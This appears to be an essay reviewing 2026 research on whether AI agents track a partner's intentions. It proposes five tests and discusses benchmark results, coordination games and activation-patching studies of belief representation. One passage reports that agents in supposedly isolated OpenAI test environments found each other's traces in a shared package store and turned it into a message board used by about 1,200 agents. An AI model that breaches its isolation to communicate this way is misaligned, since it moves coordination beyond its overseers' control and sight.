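Interrupting the agent seems to help more than informing it, but the experiment differs greatly from Mira's workshop. The partners were programs, and the estimate covers only what a partner is doing, chosen from a short list that people wrote. Such a list would include "looking for a room" but not why Mira wants the room. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also mostly scored higher than the new agent.

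### Five tests

An agent that tracks Mira's intention should pass five tests:

1. Its behaviour changes when her intention changes but the wording of her request doesn't.
2. Its behaviour stays the same when only the wording changes.
3. Its estimate of her intention survives a delay.
4. The estimate guides its actions as well as its answers.
5. Altering its internal representation of her intention alters its behaviour.

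Suppose Mira writes "Please sort out Friday" in two versions of the task. In the first, her earlier emails show that she will do almost anything to keep the speaker. In the second, they show that she has just lost $1,000 of her budget. The agent should look for a room that suits the speaker in the first version and for savings in the second. The emails have to differ along with her intention, because no agent can respond to a change that leaves no evidence. An agent that passes is using more than the request itself, but it may only be reacting to the word "budget". *ToMBench* (2024) compares such shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from the people watching him.

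Rewording is easier to test. "Could you find us a room for Friday?" and "need room fri thx" should lead to the same booking, and if they do, her style isn't affecting what the agent does. But an agent that books the same room for everyone would also pass, so this result means little by itself. The testers also need to check that both versions mean the same thing, since adding "urgently" could rightly change what the agent does.

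To test whether the agent retains a preference over time, Mira could mention on Monday that she would rather cut lunch than lose the speaker. After two hundred emails and a compaction, the speaker's train fare goes up. If the agent saves the money on lunch, it has kept her preference in its context, a summary or a file. But it may not still be tracking her, because it could have kept an outdated estimate in the same way. In some runs, she should therefore change her mind before the fare goes up, to test whether the agent updates its estimate.

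For the test of action, the researchers can ask one copy of the agent what Mira wants while another copy keeps working. They need two copies because the question might remind the agent of something it would otherwise have ignored. If the answer and the actions match, the agent has avoided Llama's failure at Rock, Paper, Scissors. But the agent's estimate of what Mira wants may not have caused its actions, since it could have copied both from the same email. A mismatch isn't conclusive either, because the DeepSeek model played well despite its poor predictions.

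The most direct way to test whether an internal representation affects an agent's behavior is to alter it. With the kitchen agent, researchers can change the numbers in its estimate. A language model's estimate, if it has one, is somewhere in its internal activity. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers one method, activation patching, in which researchers copy part of that activity from one run into another. Suppose they copy it from a run in which Mira wants to save money, and the agent drops Friday's room although it has read the same text as before. The copied activity then helps determine what the agent does. It might represent money in general rather than Mira's intention, so the researchers should check that the agent's view of what the caterer wants stays the same. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, they may have copied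 the wrong part.

### If the imitation is good enough

Someone who holds the functional view of intention might object that good enough imitation counts as tracking. Riemer's team holds a similar view about theory of mind. They define it by what an agent can do, and argue that an agent can have it without an explicit model of another mind.

The objection is right about an agent whose behaviour would depend on Mira's intention in every possible situation. That agent would not be imitating cooperation as defined here, however it worked. But Mira sees only some of an agent's behaviour, and from that an imitator may be as hard to spot as Searle's strangers were before the rain stopped.

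Unfamiliar cases are better for telling whether an assistant is tracking an intention or imitating cooperation. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) shows that an observer who has inferred someone's goal can predict what she will do in a new situation or under new constraints. A habit learned from ordinary cases gives much less guidance. The DeepSeek model that did well against fixed moves lost 0.91 points a round at the same game when its opponent followed a tit-for-tat rule, though it coped with such a partner in one of two other games. By contrast, Laidlaw's assistant helped build houses it had never seen in training, and did better than assistants trained by imitation.

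Unfamiliar cases are hard to find for a language model because its training text covers almost everything. An agent can also fail an unfamiliar case because the task is too difficult, even if it knows what its partner wants. Researchers can check for this by telling another copy of the agent the goal outright and seeing whether it also fails.

Suppose the speaker loses her voice on Thursday night but can still travel. Mira's emails suggest that she mainly wants the guests to meet this speaker, so a good partner might propose that the speaker type her answers to the guests' questions while someone reads them out. If the agent proposes this only when Mira has stated her goal, and otherwise looks for a substitute speaker, it can plan for a goal it is given but hasn't inferred hers from the emails.

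## What tests show about partner tracking in current agents

Researchers have mostly tested agents on parts of this ability rather than whole tasks like Mira's workshop. Their experiments use simulated houses, games and map puzzles, usually with another program as the partner, and each is relevant to only one or two of the five tests.

### An open fridge that nobody mentions

The fourth test measures whether an agent's estimate of its partner guides its actions as well as its answers. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) uses 300 tasks set in a simulated house, most of them for two or three agents. Each agent is confined to some of the rooms, can send only a few messages, and knows things the others don't, such as which cabinet an object belongs on. The team succeeds if everything ends up in the right place and state. Afterwards, the researchers ask the agents what their teammates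 know, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. Because these questions come last, they can't act as reminders during the task.

On the harder of two task sets, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, yet they answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

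Those two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first requires three successes in a row and the second is an average over single attempts. The table gives single-attempt results for both, as percentages. The researchers counted missing runs of the last three models as failures.

| Model | Standard set: completed | Standard set: answered | Hard set: completed | Hard set: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
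| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

The hard set still shows a large gap between reporting and acting, but on the standard set the averages are almost equal, and both Gemini models did better at acting than at reporting. The standard-set results fit poorly with the view that models generally hold more information about their partners than they can use.

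The way the researchers made the hard set probably explains some of the difference. A coding agent wrote the tasks for both sets after seeing existing tasks as examples. Current models had failed 80% of the examples used for the standard set and 90% of those used for the hard set. This pushes the coding agent towards tasks that models can't complete, but not towards questions they can't answer, and the models answered far more questions correctly on the hard set. So the hard set shows that on some tasks models answer questions much better than they act, but not how common such tasks are. Judging by the published percentages, each set's results also come from only 40 tasks.

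Completing a task is also harder than answering a question about it, because one late message can ruin everyone's work. And some belief questions may require little insight. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that someone can pass the classic false-belief test by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

The failed runs are more convincing than the scores. Juneja and colleagues read 40 of them and attributed 37 to problems with who knew what. In seven, an agent passed on a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did the physical job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. One agent opened a fridge and told none of the agents that needed it opened. Another repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter, rather like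 the CooperBench agents that ignored what they had been told about each other's work.

Every task had first passed a trial run in which all the agents had all the private information. The tasks were therefore possible to complete, though a weak model might still have failed for reasons unrelated to its partners. In another trial, the researchers relaxed their checks on the private notes. Some notes then told agents how to coordinate, and the pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Agents evidently follow a plan for who should tell whom more easily than they devise one, so Mira may get better results if she writes down which news she needs from her agent and when.

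### Guessing the partner's next move

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, October 2026) tested a simulated person and a robot that couldn't send each other messages. They worked together on 1,000 household chores, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. The same language model controlled both, but each saw only its own surroundings. The researchers varied whether the agents could see what their partner was doing when they were in the same room, whether they pooled what they knew about objects in that room, and whether each had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

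The table shows how seeing the partner affected wasted effort (unnecessary rearrangements as a share of all actions) and how predicting affected success. In each case the agents had no other help.

| Model | Wasted effort: partner unseen | Wasted effort: partner seen | Success: no prediction | Success: with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% | 58.5% | 60.9% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% | 36.5% | 76.0% | 72.9% |
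| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% | 33.0% | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 28.1% | 82.3% | 75.2% |

Every model wasted less effort when it could see its partner. This is modestly encouraging on the first test, which asks whether an agent's behaviour changes with its partner's intention, although these agents saw only what the partner was doing. Pooling knowledge about objects shortened the chores by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek. Predicting lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points. The researchers ran each setting only once, so any single drop could be chance, but it is hard to dismiss 15 drops in 16 comparisons as chance.

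Predicting may have hurt because the predictions were often wrong. Under the strictest scoring, the best model correctly predicted even the type of the partner's next action, such as picking something up, only about 35% of the time. Predicting hurt DeepSeek less when its predictions were more accurate. With no shared information, its robot correctly named the type of a current or next action 28% of the time, and predicting lowered its success rate by 7.1 points. With the most information, it was right 49% of the time, and the drop was 2.4 points. The agents also wasted less effort when predicting in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests that they were leaving jobs for a partner who then didn't do them. *MindZero* (2026), which tests assistants on a building task, describes a similar risk when a helper settles on the wrong goal too early.

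But the prompt may also be responsible. The version that asked for predictions was longer and also described everything the partner could do. The agent had to fit its reasoning, its prediction and its own action into at most 250 tokens. It also had to predict a single action, whereas an agent tracking its partner would keep several possibilities open. For the Llama models, how much predicting hurt performance was unrelated to how accurate the predictions were.

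Two further experiments could separate these explanations. In one, agents would predict something irrelevant of the same length. If this did as much harm, the prompt would be the cause. In the other, agents would be told what their partner was actually about to do. If this helped, the problem would be the agents' model of their partner. The best clue so far comes from runs in which both agents had the location of everything. In those runs, predicting lowered the larger Llama's score by at most 1.6 points, but it lowered the smaller one's by about as much as before. I suspect that the extra work overloads a small model, while a larger model's losses come more from acting on wrong guesses.

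Modeling a partner can still help. Goel and colleagues' kitchen agent benefited from an estimate of its partner, but a separate program made that estimate and was usually right. *ToM2Vec* (2026) instead trains an agent to predict its partner's reasoning in a compact internal form. The agent wouldn't have to write the prediction out, but it could still act on a wrong one. If Mira's agent expects her to pay the caterer, it should check that she has paid before it crosses the payment off.

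### Meeting in the middle

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, November 2026) compares pairs of agents with pairs of people in a game about risk. Players choose one of nine places to look for food. The further out they go, the more they can win and the more likely a predator is to catch them. They first play 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner. In each round with a partner, each player predicts the other's choice and then makes their own, and the pair goes to the midpoint of their two choices.

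The researchers gave 800 Llama 3.3 70B agents instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold, and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game. In both groups, the cautious partner became bolder on average and the bold one more cautious. From these averages alone, the agents might seem to have learned to compromise.

From round to round, people adjusted to their partner more than agents did. People moved more when they were further from their partner, with an estimated effect of −0.371, compared with −0.076 for agents. People also responded when their partner had just moved towards them (−0.147), but the effect for agents (−0.016) was too small to distinguish from zero, even with 800 agents. In a statistical model of their choices, the partner's outcome had a weight of 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and the weight was zero or less for 42% of the agents.

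Reward probably explains part of why the agents converged. Playing alone, agents with cautious instructions earned an average of 7.7 per round, compared with 12.1 for neutral ones and 14.7 for bold ones. A cautious agent could therefore gain by moving outwards whatever its partner did, and the cautious agents did adjust more than the bold ones. Among people, the bold partners adjusted more. The difference in reward doesn't explain why the bold agents pulled back.

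This is evidence that these agents fail the first test, because they barely reacted to their partner's latest move, which is a sign of what the partner wants. But they all ran on one model from 2024, and an agent told to avoid risk may resist compromise just because it is following instructions. Agents do better when a partner says outright what has changed, as Zou and colleagues' web agents did when users revised their requests.

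Large groups of agents can mislead an observer in the same way as pairs. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a repeated game in which hundreds of players each choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. With a version of Llama 4, the model that best matched people's behaviour, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. But when the players were arranged in a regular grid, individual agents' cooperation rates varied less than half as much as people's, and the agents responded differently to what their neighbours had just done.

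### Notes that a partner happens to read

Agents can work together successfully without any sign that they know they have a partner. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. The instructions described the store as each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four shared it.

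Two of the four agents each had half of a problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and the second those of 659838 (39). Each had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's sum. Both saved their own result, looked at the store again, found the other's sum and submitted the right answer.

Agents running on GPT-6 Astra did this in 49 of 50 runs. A second researcher who rebuilt the experiment from a written description got 47 of 50. Both figures fell to zero when the researchers secretly gave each agent a private store.

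The agents wrote down their halves just as reliably when nobody else could read them, in 50 of 50 runs, so they didn't need a partner in mind to produce what looks like teamwork in the successful pairs. They couldn't tell a shared store from a private one, so this doesn't show that they would ignore a partner they knew about. None of the 100 Astra agents that read another agent's entry in the first experiment mentioned another party in its recorded reasoning. A few agents running on other models did, including a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that expected to find a value "from another worker".

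Most of the difference came from one sentence in the instructions, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without it, a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry in only 1 of 50 runs, because the agents looked at the store once, when it was empty, and didn't look again. An instruction to look again changes what the agent has been asked to do, so this result isn't a failure of the second test, which checks whether behaviour stays the same when only the wording changes.

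Claude Sonnet 5 pairs seldom coordinated, because the agents rarely saved their halves. But when the researchers put the partner's value in the store in advance, the pairs succeeded in 48 and 50 of 50 runs. A low score on a teamwork test may therefore reflect only a failure to save information.

Agents sometimes recognise that other agents are present and organise with them, which goes much further than reading a useful note. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments, which were supposed to be isolated, noticed each other's traces in a shared store of software packages. They turned part of the store into a message board, which about 1,200 agents used within a week.

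### A light for a cat

Better evidence on the second test comes from a game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026). Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair wins 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light for free, but she and Bob have never agreed what it means. She can also give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a net gain of 5. Either player can instead end the game for a small reward.

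With an unfamiliar partner, Alice should remove the wall. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 used the light instead. Gemini first noted that the choice of meaning was arbitrary, then decided that the light naturally meant "cat", while GPT-5.2 decided that it naturally meant "dog". Several models turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, played the game correctly.

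The researchers then replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", or translated the game into German. The payoffs stayed the same, but several models changed their strategy. GPT models removed the wall more often with the coloured lights, and Qwen3-14B gave up more often, especially in German. The new labels weren't a good reason to change strategy, because neither colour stands for a cat better than the other. A change of label can be a good reason in games where labels give partners a sensible way to coordinate.

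Newer models gave mixed results. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. When the researchers gave both players the same short written principles for coordinating, the models they tested consistently took the safe 5, so agents can follow shared conventions even when they can't guess each other's.

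Copies of one model often coordinate better than this. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies that couldn't communicate beat a standard game-theoretic benchmark in most kinds of two-player game, though they were much less reliable in teams. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested seven models on 300 pairs of words and found that a model could generally signal a target word to a copy of itself through ordinary text, while pairs of different models did worse.

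These are real successes, but an agent can predict a copy of itself by asking what it would do in the copy's place, and it can't count on that working with Mira. The method can fail even with copies. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical model, it went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to 5%, and it switched the light on for both animals.

### What collaborators had in mind

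When the partner is a person, researchers can ask what she was thinking. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 25 pairs of people work on a map puzzle. The guide had a map showing a route, and the follower had to draw the same route on a map without one, using only written messages for help. Afterwards, each person went back over every message and pen stroke and recorded what they had thought at that moment, including whether they believed their partner had understood them. This produced records for 2,987 actions.

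Six models then tried to predict these records one turn ahead. Their predictions were correct 67–84% of the time for what followers thought about their partner, and 34–58% of the time for what guides thought. Chen and colleagues suggest that guides do more planning and monitoring that never appears in their messages.

The higher figures are less impressive than they seem. In the test sessions, people recorded that their partner had understood and was aligned with them about 65% of the time, so a program that always predicted this would score about 65% overall. It might score higher for followers and lower for guides, since the published shares combine the two. Mira most needs her agent to notice misunderstandings, but people recorded these only about 3% of the time, so a model could miss every one and still score well.

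Training on such records seems to help. A small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained on some of the sessions, scored 84% for followers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no such training, scored 70–76%. However, the published averages imply there were only six test sessions.

The dataset covers at most half of the fourth test, because the models reported what people thought but didn't have to work with those people. Information about these thoughts also improved predictions of people's actions surprisingly little. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.5 what a follower was thinking, its accuracy in predicting the type of the follower's next action rose by two percentage points.

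This benchmark also doesn't cover the third test, whether an estimate survives a delay. The models received the record of what the person had thought earlier each time, so they never had to carry their own estimate forward. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent can give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping a consistent model of them or revising it when the evidence changes. Wang and colleagues' compaction experiments come closer to testing this, since their agents had to retain an instruction to wait after losing the original message.

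### Turning coffee into beer

The fifth test requires researchers to alter what a model represents about someone and see whether its behaviour changes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with simple stories in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes is in the cup.

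The researchers found that Llama 3 70B works this out in two steps. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second in the story. When the question comes, it uses those marks to find that the answer is the second drink, then retrieves the word "coffee". The researchers call this looking back.

They tested the explanation by copying internal activity from a run on another story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. Copying late activity, from after the model had retrieved the word, changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying earlier activity changed it to "beer". Beer is the first drink in the original story, so we should expect this answer if the copied activity meant "the first drink", even though it is wrong for both stories. Copying the late activity worked in all 80 cases, and copying the earlier activity also worked consistently. They found similar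 results in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B.

When the story also states that one character can see the other, the model takes a further step to look up what the observed character did and add it to the observer's beliefs. This makes the result harder to explain by word order alone, though the same mechanism might also answer questions unrelated to beliefs. Prakash and colleagues regard looking back as a general way for models to retrieve information from a text.

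This is the strongest evidence here that a language model can represent what someone else believes and use that representation. But the models answered questions about characters in a story and had no partner. The researchers also used only stories that the model already answered correctly, so the result explains how the model succeeds but doesn't measure how often it does.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers found patterns of activity in two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, that corresponded to a story character's beliefs. Pushing the activity along those patterns changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks the researchers hadn't used to find the patterns. Representations of beliefs also tend to be better in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

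However, the representations of other people's beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while those of what was true in the story were fairly stable. The second test looks for this same weakness, which here was found inside the model. If agents built on newer models share it, Mira's agent could have a reliable record that the speaker is coming on Friday but a much less reliable one of whether Mira knows.
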